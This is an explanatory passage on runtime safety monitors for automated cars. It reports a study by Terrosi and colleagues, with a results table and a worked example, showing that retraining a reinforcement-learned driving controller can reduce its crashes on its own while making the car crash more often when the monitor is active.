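Unnecessary braking can also cause the failure that a monitor should prevent, because the car behind may not stop in time. Terrosi and colleagues note that such rear-end collisions are common in road tests of some automated cars. One second of unnecessary braking at 6 m/s² takes a follower from 10 metres behind the lead vehicle to 13 metres behind and leaves it 6 m/s slower than that vehicle, so the gap passes the band's upper limit a third of a second later.

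### How better training can weaken a monitor

Terrosi and colleagues show that engineers cannot always reuse a monitor's test results after retraining the controller. If the monitor prevented 75 percent of crashes with the old controller, a new controller that crashes half as often on its own will not necessarily make the whole car crash half as often.

The researchers trained one neural network by reinforcement learning to drive in a simulated town and saved five versions during training. Each version drove 2,400 trips with different routes and traffic. They then replayed every trip with the laser-based monitor but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so false alarms could not cause accidents. The table compares the second and fifth versions, which crashed least without the monitor.

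| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented (%) | Crashes per km with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76 | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Second | 0.48 | 73 | 0.130 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Fifth | 0.32 | 54 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75 | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60 | 0.204 |
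| Twice of both | Second | 0.74 | 74 | 0.192 |
| Twice of both | Fifth | 0.55 | 60 | 0.220 |

In all four kinds of traffic, the fifth version was safer than the second when both ran without the monitor, but less safe when both ran with it. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26 percent less often than the second without the monitor and 18 percent more often with it. An engineer who assumed that the monitor prevented the same share of crashes for both versions would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate with the monitor by 39 percent.

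More training can make a controller crash less on its own but more with the monitor, if it replaces crashes the monitor usually prevents with ones it usually doesn't. Suppose a controller on its own would crash 80 times by driving into slow cars and 20 times by swerving, and the monitor prevents 90 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second. That leaves 24 crashes. After more training, the controller on its own would crash 30 times by driving into slow cars and 28 times by swerving. Its own crashes fall from 100 to 58, but about 25 now remain with the monitor. If both kinds of crash had become rarer, the car would have become safer with the monitor too.

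Without the monitor, the simulated car crashed about once every one to three kilometres, and all five versions came from a single training run. Terrosi and colleagues therefore claim only that the effect exists, not that it is common. Some of the differences, such as 0.120 against 0.125, are small enough to be chance. Even so, a safety argument cannot rely on an old test of the monitor, and engineers have to test the controller and monitor together after every retraining. A monitor learned from simulations also needs new training data, because the old labels describe what the old controller did.

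An enforcer based on the braking rule has the advantage that its guarantee still holds after the controller is retrained, as long as the car brakes as assumed and measures the gap correctly. But retraining the camera network that measures the gap can invalidate the guarantee.
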